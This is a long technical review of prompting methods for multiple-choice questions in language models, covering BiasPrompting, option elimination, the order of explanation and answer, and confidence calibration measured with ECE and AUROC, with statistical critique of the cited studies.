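Compared with answering directly, BiasPrompting raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. On average, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. BiasPrompting also beat chain of thought in 12 of the 15, but chain of thought was a weak baseline here because it did worse than answering directly in ten of them.

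Adding chain of thought to the final step, so that the model reasoned about its five sentences before choosing, brought no consistent gain. Vu and colleagues tried this with Mistral and DeepSeek on three datasets. Accuracy rose by less than a point in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three, with DeepSeek losing 11 points on StrategyQA. (The paper has some loose ends here. Its text gives Mistral on CommonsenseQA as a case where the addition hurt, although its figures show a rise of half a point, and DeepSeek's CommonsenseQA score with BiasPrompting alone is 48.5 in one table and 46.7 in another.)

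Small models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, so Vu and colleagues also shuffled the options into three random orders. For all three models, BiasPrompting had a higher median accuracy than direct answering, and its accuracy varied less between orders. Three orders are too few to measure this variation well, but the result makes sense because the model writes each explanation from the question and one option. The order of the list can therefore affect only the final step.

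Vu and colleagues also count the questions that only one of the three methods got right. BiasPrompting had the highest count in most cases, which they take as a sign of "latent reasoning capabilities". The count leaves out the questions that only BiasPrompting got wrong, so it shows that the method gives different answers but not that they are better overall.

### Which gains are larger than chance

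Vu and colleagues write that all their reported improvements are significant at the 5% level on a two-proportion z-test. Their own figures don't bear this out. The test divides the difference between two accuracies by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

z = (p2 − p1) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is the number of questions. The difference is significant if z is above 1.96. Mistral's rise from 53.5% to 62.6% on causal judgement is the second largest in the table. But with only 187 questions, z is 0.091 / 0.051, or about 1.8, so the rise is not significant. DeepSeek's rise on PIQA comes to about two questions out of 1,838.

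Only three of the 12 rises pass the test: Gemma's on CommonsenseQA (z = 6.2) and PIQA (3.2), and Mistral's on StrategyQA (2.8). Gemma's gain on CommonsenseQA is real, but chain of thought reached 38.0 there, so almost any extra text may have been enough to raise the score. On PIQA, Gemma's direct answers were right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing between two options would give. The scoring also required answers in a set format, so the longer prompt may have helped Gemma partly by getting it to answer in that format.

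Mistral's gain on StrategyQA is the most convincing of the three. It amounts to about 89 questions, and chain of thought made the model much worse on the same set. Since these are yes-or-no questions, Mistral argued for both answers and then chose one, much like the first layer of maieutic prompting without the checks.

As with the Com2Sense scores, a paired test would be more sensitive. On that test, Mistral's 17 extra correct answers on causal judgement would be significant if there were at most about 75 of the 187 questions that only one method got right, which is quite possible. The direction of the results is also some evidence that the method helps, since scores rose 12 times and fell twice. If the method made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. However, that figure treats the 14 changes as independent, and they aren't, because the three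 models answered the same questions. BiasPrompting probably did help these models slightly, but most of the individual gains could be noise.

### What the explanations add

Even a real gain would not show that arguing for each option caused it. BiasPrompting adds up to six sentences to the prompt before the model answers, and Gekhman and colleagues found that even repeating "Let me think." can raise accuracy. The experiment needed a control where the model wrote the same number of sentences about the question without being given an option to defend, then answered with those sentences in the prompt. Jung and colleagues ran that kind of control for maieutic prompting and found that most of the gain remained. Vu and colleagues ran no such control, and chain of thought is a poor substitute because its length varies and it usually lowered these models' scores.

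They also did not test larger models. The most similar test on newer models is *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026), which attached an explanation to every option of 2,958 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or feel. All eight models became more accurate, by between 3.7 and 14.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Luna went from 81.8% to 88.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 58.6% to 68.6%.

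However, the explanations these models read came from GPT-6.1-Sol, which knew the correct answers. It was told to support the correct option from the story and each wrong option with a plausible mistake. A model could therefore find the answer by looking for the explanation without a mistake. BiasPrompting doesn't provide this clue, because the answering model writes every explanation itself without knowing which option is correct.

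Chung and colleagues did control for length. They tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text, on 249 questions it had previously answered correctly. It scored 96.4% with no explanations, 96.8% with the same neutral filler under every option, and 99.0% with each option's own explanation. When the researchers swapped the explanations of the correct option and one wrong option, accuracy fell to 25.3%, even though they had warned in the prompt that any explanation was untrusted and that a bad one did not make its option wrong.

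A further 1,554 questions were ones that Jev had previously got wrong. Its accuracy on these was 10.0% with no explanations and 71.0% with an explanation for each option. When every option carried the correct option's explanation, accuracy was 69.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from having that explanation in the prompt.

This suggests that BiasPrompting works when the model writes something informative about the correct option, and can backfire when its best sentence is about a wrong one, as with "New York" and the revolving door. Explanations written from the answer key changed Jev's answer from wrong to right on 7.0% of the 2,958 questions, but still changed it from right to wrong on 3.3%.

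### Models that already reason about the options

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default, often go through the options without a special prompt. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* using HiToM, a set of 15-option questions about stories in which characters hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. The models often searched for superficial reasons to accept an option instead of working through the story. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the answer directly, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, removing the options lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 51.0%.

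Part of the gain may come from the limit on reply length. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The cap may have caused some of those errors by cutting replies off while the model was still going through the options.

Gong and colleagues then tried nearly the opposite of BiasPrompting. The model reasoned without seeing the options, with a limit on the length of its reasoning, and saw them only when it had to choose. This raised accuracy on the HiToM dataset but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where questions such as why one child smiles at another have many reasonable answers. The model would settle on an explanation that matched none of the options, and then choose badly. In such cases, starting from the options at least keeps the reasoning relevant to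 the choice.

Seeing the options first can also raise a model's score for reasons that have little to do with knowing the answer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Large models did better when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer in free text, because they could work backwards from the options or rule some out. A gain from justifying every option might likewise come from better use of clues in the options, and that gain would not carry over to questions without them.

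### Explaining why options are wrong

The opposite approach is process of elimination, in which the model looks for wrong options instead of defending each one. People often do this in exams, but early attempts with language models went badly. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) found that models were unreliable at elimination even on questions with just two options, where naming the wrong one is logically the same as naming the right one. It also found that with more options, their mistakes carried over from one round of elimination to the next.

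Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, found the same weakness in newer models. They ended the prompt with "Incorrect Option:" and removed the option whose letter the model rated most probable, repeating this until one was left. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions with ten options, Gemma-3-12B scored 12.3% this way, little better than guessing, compared with 43.0% when it chose an answer directly. Elimination also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 28.8%. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happens because training data contains far more examples of right answers than of wrong ones.

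Elimination works better when the model isn't asked which options are wrong. *POE* (2023) had a model score every option in the ordinary way, masked the low scorers and had it choose from the rest. This helped most on logical reasoning. Zhu and colleagues improved on this by scoring options with the probabilities of their letters, corrected for the model's general preference for some letters, and by deleting the weak options instead of masking them. In one version, they drop every option whose log probability is below the average. If four options have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the cut-off is about 18%, so the model chooses between the first two.

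Across six Gemma and Qwen models, this method raised average accuracy from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro and from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options. The first step always keeps the model's original top choice, so it can't remove a correct answer that the model would have chosen anyway, although the model can still choose wrongly in the second step.

None of these successes involved explanations, so they show that narrowing the list can help, but not that a model benefits from writing out why an option is wrong. There is little evidence on that, and it isn't encouraging. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, gave models worked examples of reasoning about each option in turn and found no improvement. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for eliminations and an explanation, and awards a point for each wrong option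 removed but nothing if the correct one is removed. The reply format puts the list of eliminated options before the explanation, so the explanation can't change the list.

### Right answers with bad reasons

A model can also choose the correct answer but be unable to explain why each option is right or wrong. In 2025, *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* tested this on 21 models from three families, using GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models had to choose an answer and justify every option, and were marked on both. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the answer counted.

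Some drop was certain, because a mark that requires a correct answer and good reasons can't be higher than a mark for the answer alone. The drop therefore doesn't show that justifying the options made the models choose worse. Its size shows how many correct answers came with reasons that failed the marking. If a model gets 70% of answers right but only 45% once its reasons count, that is more than a third of its correct answers. Some of those reasons may have been incomplete rather than false, since a model that correctly explains why B is right could still lose the mark for a poor account of D. That would fit the ratings Chen and colleagues collected, in which people judged medical explanations correct more often than complete.

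Bad reasoning can also lead to right answers. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) sorted replies in which the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. Sometimes a model made a small calculation error and picked the nearest number on the list, which was correct. In about 11% of GPT-4o's flawed replies to multiple-choice questions, the model reached the correct answer, "Something else", through faulty steps. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of a Gemma model's flawed replies combined a correct guess with wrong reasoning.

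Chung and colleagues measured this mismatch by having models choose from every possible pairing of an option with an explanation. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the correct option with a wrong explanation 1.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 13.0% of the time. All eight models more often made the reverse error, choosing the correct explanation with a wrong option. Llama did this in 23.8% of cases.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) argues for tests that grade the explanation along with the choice. But an explanation is difficult to grade if the grader sees nothing else. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, models answered from the options without seeing the question, and GPT-5 then judged from their reasoning whether each answer was correct. The reasoning matched the models' answers, but GPT-5 found no obvious signs in it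 of which answers were right.

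## Justifying every option to estimate confidence

BiasPrompting has a model argue for every option in order to choose one. The same arguments could also help a user decide whether to trust an answer the model has already given. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models, mainly GPT-3.5. Its method keeps the original answer regardless of the justifications, so it can't raise accuracy. It succeeds if it gives right answers higher confidence scores than wrong ones.

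Li and colleagues were trying to correct models' tendency to be too confident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense later measured this bias in six open-weight models on exam-style questions (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was. Depending on how they asked for confidence, the average was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

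### From justifications to a score

The model first answers the question directly, and this is the answer being tested. It then receives a separate prompt for each option, asking it to justify that option as correct. Unlike BiasPrompting's first prompt, these prompts apparently include the other options, since the model criticises them in some of its justifications.

In the next prompt, the model receives the question, the options and all the justifications, and assigns a probability to each option. The score is the probability it gives to the answer being tested. Because the order of the justifications affects this number, the method repeats the prompt with the order reversed and averages the two results.

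In one example, the question is how to repair a torn shirt. Both options involve sewing the fabric together, but B turns the shirt inside out first. GPT-3.5 wrongly chose A, with a probability of 0.7, before seeing any justifications. It then justified A by saying that it avoids unnecessary steps, and B by saying that turning the shirt inside out hides the stitches. The model gave A a probability of 0.6 when A's justification came first and 0.3 when B's did. Averaging these gives a score of 0.45, which is low enough to suggest checking the answer, although the answer being scored is still A.

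### Two measures of confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of 10 points each. They find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

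Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them and gets four right, and it is 70% confident in the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 30 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The six right and four wrong answers in this example make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

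If the model had stated 80% and 40% instead, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would still be 0.71. Stating 60% every time would also give an ECE of zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the confidence would not help identify which answers to check. Lowering a model's confidence on every answer can therefore improve ECE without making that confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

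### Ordinary reasoning as a control

Li and colleagues used 300 questions from each of six datasets. The task in IMDB and Flipkart is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and in SNLI and HANS it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5, multiplied by 100 so that guessing scores 50. "Agreement" is the share of 30 sampled chains of thought that reach the answer under test.

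| Dataset (options, accuracy) | Probabilities, no explanations | Agreement | Every option justified | Ordinary chains of thought instead | Every option justified, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2, 95%) | 82.8 | 75.6 | 87.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Flipkart (2, 85%) | 79.3 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| SNLI (3, 62%) | 63.6 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| HANS (2, 62%) | 53.3 | 59.4 | 69.9 | 53.7 | 60.7 |
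| CommonsenseQA (5, 71%) | 69.4 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| PIQA (2, 86%) | 76.8 | 76.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

Justifying every option beat both agreement and plain probabilities on all six datasets. It also had the lowest ECE on five of them, including 0.009 on CommonsenseQA. On the sixth, SNLI, it had the best AUROC but the worst ECE, 0.157.

These gains could have come from having more reasoning in the prompt. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the justifications in the final prompt with the same number of ordinary chains of thought, so a five-option question had five. The model wrote each chain of thought from the question alone, p(E|Q), whereas it had written each justification from the question and a given answer, p(E|Q,A).

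AUROC fell on all six datasets, including from 83.5 to 78.7 on CommonsenseQA and from 69.9 to 53.7 on HANS, which is little better than guessing. The HANS drop is well beyond chance, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 25 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The same calculation gives an interval of −2 to +12 points for the CommonsenseQA drop, so that drop alone could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop on all six datasets.

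The effect of ordinary reasoning varied by task. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was 69.4 with no explanations, 78.7 with ordinary chains of thought and 83.5 with a justification for each option. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without naming an answer to justify, much as in Jung and colleagues' control for maieutic prompting. Some of the gain may come from averaging two orders, since the probabilities without explanations came from a single prompt. On HANS, ordinary reasoning added almost nothing, and on the two review datasets it did worse than no explanations.

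A likely reason is that sampled chains of thought tend to repeat one another. If GPT-3.5 wrongly classifies one sentence as following from another, both of its chains of thought will probably support that answer, and the final prompt will contain two arguments for the same mistake. Justifying both options ensures that the prompt also contains an argument for the other option. The control can't show whether the model has to be given that option to produce an argument for it. Selecting chains of thought that happened to reach different options would help to settle this.

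On some tasks, the model also had to be given the justifications together. When Li and colleagues gave it one at a time and averaged the scores, AUROC fell to 54.1 on HANS and 68.5 on SNLI, but only to 80.3 on CommonsenseQA, and it rose slightly on PIQA. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as HANS and SNLI require, may depend more on comparing the justifications directly.

The HANS result also depends on how the prompt asks for justifications. Across three rewordings, AUROC averaged 62.7 instead of 69.9, which would reduce the advantage over ordinary chains of thought from 16 points to 9.

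### Which justification comes first

Using only one order of justifications lowered AUROC on all six datasets, though only slightly on CommonsenseQA. The score fell from 87.9 to 75.9 on IMDB and from 81.3 to 71.7 on Flipkart, both below the scores for plain probabilities. The Flipkart score was also below that of the control with ordinary chains of thought.

As in the torn-shirt example, GPT-3.5 favoured whichever option was justified first when asked whether to remove dog hair from a couch with a dry sponge (A) or a damp one (B). It had initially chosen B, wrongly, with a confidence of 0.7. After the justifications, it gave B 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, for an average score of 0.5. The lower score was an improvement, but the model's preference depended entirely on the order.

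Reversing the order of the justifications may itself help estimate confidence. If one justification is clearly better, the model should prefer it both times, and the average will stay high. Otherwise, the model's choice depends on the order, and the average ends up near the middle. Part of the method's success may therefore come from asking twice, regardless of what the justifications contain. CAPE, a competing method that averages the probabilities from five differently formatted prompts, did better than justifying every option on HANS (71.9) and PIQA (87.9).

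### The opposite result on GLM-4

On GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, justifying every option scored 72.5 on CommonsenseQA, while agreement among chains of thought scored 83.1, even with five samples per question instead of 30. Plain probabilities scored 72.3, so the justifications added almost nothing. On the other two datasets tried with GLM-4, justifying every option scored higher than agreement, by 82.0 to 66.4 on HANS and 83.3 to 73.4 on Flipkart.

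Li and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, so any explanation is conjecture, but chance may account for some of it. Another of their measures, which rises with the share of right answers, suggests that GLM-4 made few mistakes on CommonsenseQA. If it got 90% right, its AUROC would depend on the scores of just 30 wrong answers, and an interval for the gap would run from roughly 0 to 21 points.

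GLM-4 may also have justified wrong options too convincingly. Several options in a CommonsenseQA question can sound reasonable, as in the revolving-door example. Five equally fluent justifications would barely change the model's probabilities, which matches the result. In HANS, by contrast, the two options contradict each other, and the sentences limit what a model can plausibly argue for the wrong one. A model reasoning freely can abandon an option it can't support, so disagreement among its chains of thought may be a better sign of doubt.

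The results with Gemini 1.0 Pro provide little support for justifying every option either. The method wasn't the best on any of the three datasets tested, although combining it with CAPE's varied prompts was the best on two. Li and colleagues found that Gemini often explained its own choice instead of the option it was told to defend.

### Rival answers and newer models

Current models usually reason before answering, so justifying every option may add less. In one test on GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues estimated confidence in the answer that most of the model's chains of thought had reached. On CommonsenseQA, justifying every option scored 75.0, hardly better than the 74.3 for agreement.

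Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested how considering rival answers affects reasoning models' confidence estimates. They had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, keeping only the parts that supported the final answer. On trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 78.2 to 73.4. The one-sided reasoning left the model about as badly calibrated as having no chain of thought, which gave an ECE of 0.150.

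Asking for a probability for every option, without a separate justification for each, takes less computation. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tried this with GPT-4.1 on three sets of hard multiple-choice questions. AUROC rose from 64.8 when the model rated only its own answer to 76.0 when it gave probabilities for all the options, and ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.136. Much of the benefit came from making the probabilities add up to 1. Without that requirement AUROC was 68.0, but dividing the same numbers by their total afterwards raised it to 75.0. Two smaller Qwen3 models gained only one to three points of AUROC from the full method.

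Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, object that a model rating all the rival answers in one prompt can use arithmetic to make its confidences add up to 100%, which hides its uncertainty. A model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. They therefore have the model write rival answers and rate each one separately, then divide its confidence in the original answer by the total, here 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. On short factual questions without options, this raised AUROC from 64.4 to 72.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 61.7 to 66.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement among ten samples scored higher, at about 75 for both models, and averaging the two methods scored 78.6 and 76.2, respectively.

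Considering rival answers doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) asked 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions. Across all question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science ones.

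Listing possible answers can slightly worsen calibration on easy questions. In Chhikara's *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), GPT-4o's ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.071 to 0.083 when the prompt offered four options. On a harder set, ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but the list included the correct answer and accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, so the improvement came in large part from accuracy rising toward the model's confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes similarly mixed results from earlier studies that asked models for several candidate answers.

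For newer models, there is reasonable evidence that spreading probability over rival answers lowers ECE, and weaker evidence that it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. None of these later experiments repeats Li and colleagues' control, so the case for writing a justification for each option still depends on results from GPT-3.5.

A related test on more recent models shows that ECE can improve when AUROC does not. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether code changes written by the same model would work, with or without first looking for bugs. The bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence fell almost equally on good and bad code, and its AUROC fell from 58 to 55. AUROC rose from 55 to 64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 51 to 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 100 tasks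 neither gain was statistically significant.

Users with a record of a model's past answers may have a better option. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence partly from how often the model was right on similar tasks when its confidence was similar. On models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method's AUROC matched or beat that of measuring agreement among ten sampled answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, with about a tenth of the compute for generating answers. They did not compare it with justifying every option.

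## Explaining before the answer or after it

In their experiments, Li and colleagues told the model which option to justify. Most users let the model pick its own answer, and their prompts determine only whether it explains before or after answering.

An explanation can affect the answer letter only if the model writes the explanation first. The letter's probability then depends on both the question and the explanation, p(A|Q,E), instead of on the question alone, p(A|Q). Writing down intermediate results can also help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a car that travels for 2 hours at 60 km/h and 3 hours at 80 km/h. If the model has already written the two distances, 120 km and 240 km, it only has to add them and divide by 5 hours.

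Reasoning before answering should help most on questions that take several steps, and least on questions that only require recall. But reasoning models write a chain of thought before their visible reply, so a prompt that makes them answer first may change only the order of what the user sees.

### Which questions gain from reasoning first

*ChainLM* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning before the answer with reasoning after it on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without answer options. ChatGPT got 76.8% right when it reasoned first and 68.7% when it answered first. The size of that gap may not mean much, because the scores depended heavily on the prompt. In another test on the same problems, ChatGPT scored 63.2% when told to use five reasoning steps, which is lower than its answer-first score.

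*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, comparing direct answers with answers given after reasoning. A direct answer is a reasonable stand-in for an answer followed by an explanation, since the explanation couldn't change it. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
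|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 21.7 → 34.3 | 29.1 → 48.0 | 24.4 → 52.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.1 → 69.0 | 70.5 → 74.2 | 62.3 → 76.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 65.1 → 65.3 | 56.4 → 63.1 | 54.2 → 64.3 |
| PIQA | 80.4 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 66.6 → 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 → 62.9 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| StrategyQA with the needed facts supplied | 73.4 → 80.8 | 76.0 → 81.7 | 71.2 → 73.8 |

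Reasoning helped all three models most on algebra, where the accuracy of their direct answers was not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The gains were smaller on everyday knowledge, and Mistral got slightly worse on two datasets. Supplying the facts for StrategyQA roughly doubled the gain from reasoning for Mistral and Llama, but not for OLMo.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) tested prompts that asked for the answer before the reasoning and prompts that asked for the reasoning first. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, reasoning first raised accuracy by 2.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 5.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini scored the same reasoning first as with a plain prompt.

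The result was different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Claude, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored 0.8 to 3.4 points higher when they answered first, while Gemini scored 1.6 points lower. The MMLU gains for Gemini and Llama are too large to be due to chance, but the TruthfulQA differences amount to 28 questions at most and could be due to chance.

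Claude's replies to two questions show how each order can go wrong. When it answered first, it wrote that Nigeria had never won a Nobel Prize, then defended this by arguing that Wole Soyinka's prize belonged to him and not to the country. When it reasoned first, its reasoning mentioned Soyinka and it answered correctly. On a question about when to watch out for vampires, Claude chose the right option, that vampires aren't real, when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it discussed vampire folklore and chose "at night".

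When the two orders gave different answers, Xie showed the model both replies and asked it for a final decision. In 11 of 16 model-dataset pairings, the model got more of the disputed questions right this way than with either order alone.

A prompt can also accidentally make a model answer before it explains. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to set out the situation and the goal before recommending an action, the model was right in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same steps inside a 60-line prompt for an interview coach, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with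 another.

In a separate trial, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car needed to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. The experiment used a single question, and its two prompts differ in length and content as well as order, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from answering first.

### When the explanation is a quotation

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, found that GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered before quoting its evidence. They used 300 items from each of five tasks, such as deciding whether a scientific abstract supports a claim or whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. For each item, the model gave a label and quoted the passages that supported it. GPT-4 was 3.6 to 5.2 points more accurate with the label first on four tasks, and 1.8 points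 less accurate on the fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy differed by about a point or less between the two orders on four tasks, and was 3.8 points higher with the label first on the other.

Each task had 300 items, so an unpaired test could not rule out chance for any one of these differences. The scores also exclude replies without a valid quotation, which made up 40% of GPT-4's quote-first replies on one task and 15% on another.

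There is still good reason to expect no gain from copying a sentence that is already in the prompt, because the model doesn't work anything out by doing so. Copying may do harm if the model quotes something irrelevant and then picks a label to match. When GPT-4 labeled the scientific claims correctly, 84% of what it quoted was evidence that people had also marked, compared with only 12% when it labeled them wrongly.

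Asking for an explanation can also change an answer given before it. On a set of health questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.3% without quotations to 83.5% when it gave its answer and then the quotations. Some of the rise may come from leaving out invalid replies, and some from the worked examples in the prompt, which contained evidence that people had marked.

### Asking 38 models to explain

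In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured the effect of a simple request to explain. The experiment used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one checkable answer and no answer options. Half the prompts ended with "Provide a complete explanation." Half the prompts with this request, and half of those without it, contained a red herring, an irrelevant passage that was typically 37 words long. Each of 38 models answered every version five times.

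| Accuracy | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| Problem with a red herring | 43.6% | 49.1% |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average, with a standard error of 1.6. This may understate the benefit of writing an explanation, because the models wrote one in 58% of replies without being asked and in 93% when asked. If the request helped only by producing more explanations, accuracy rose by about 18 points (0.062 / 0.345) in the replies that gained one. That is a strong assumption, since the request may also have made the models take more care.

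Akimitsu didn't control whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and 17 of the models reasoned by default before replying. The experiment therefore measures the value of asking for an explanation, but can't show whether the order matters.

Asking for an explanation did not help models ignore the red herring, which lowered scores by 11.6 points without the request and 13.0 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the models did explain, the red herring lowered the share of replies whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share whose answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Checking only whether the answer followed from the explanation would therefore miss most of the damage.

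### Confidence rises, especially in wrong answers

Reasoning before answering can make a model more accurate and overconfident. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 MMLU questions with two prompts. One prompt required only the letter of the answer, and the other required at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter.

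Accuracy was higher with reasoning. Average confidence also rose for all seven models, and it rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. This happened in nearly every subject, with the largest increases mostly in science. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning changed accuracy little, often lowering it, but the models became considerably more confident in their wrong answers.

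The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) without and then with reasoning.

| Model | All questions | Questions with the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
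| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Across all questions, calibration got worse for five models and better for the two GPT models. The last column is more informative because it includes only questions that a model answered the same way both times. Accuracy on these questions is therefore unchanged, and any change in ECE must come from the model's confidence. ECE rose for all seven models. If Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident at every confidence level after reasoning, its average confidence on these questions rose by at least 15 points.

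Some of this increase comes from how the researchers measured confidence. Suppose a model that answers directly gives B a 60% chance and C a 40% chance. When it reasons first, six out of ten chains of thought might conclude B and the other four C. After either conclusion, the model will print the matching letter with a probability near 100%. The model is as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty is now in which chain of thought it writes, so a single reply doesn't reveal it. Sampling several replies and measuring how often they agree would reveal it.

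The larger rise on wrong answers may also be partly a ceiling effect. The models were generally more confident when they were right, so the probabilities of right answers had less room to increase. Even so, a user who relies on the final probability will see more wrong answers with high probabilities.

Fu and colleagues compare their result to a human tendency, "explaining is believing". In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler described experiments in which people became more confident in a claim after explaining why it might be true. He argued that people have to temporarily treat a claim as true to explain it, and that this affects how they see the problem and weigh the evidence.

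The parallel is loose because people in those experiments explained a claim that someone had given them, whereas these models could reason their way to any option. Koehler's account more closely fits a model that explains a given answer. Fu and colleagues offer the comparison only as an analogy and ran no experiments with people.

### Reasoning that backtracks

Reasoning models offer some evidence against the idea that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with chat models built from the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model wrote a chain of thought and then stated its confidence by choosing one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper prints identical scores for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, so one set is probably a copying error.)

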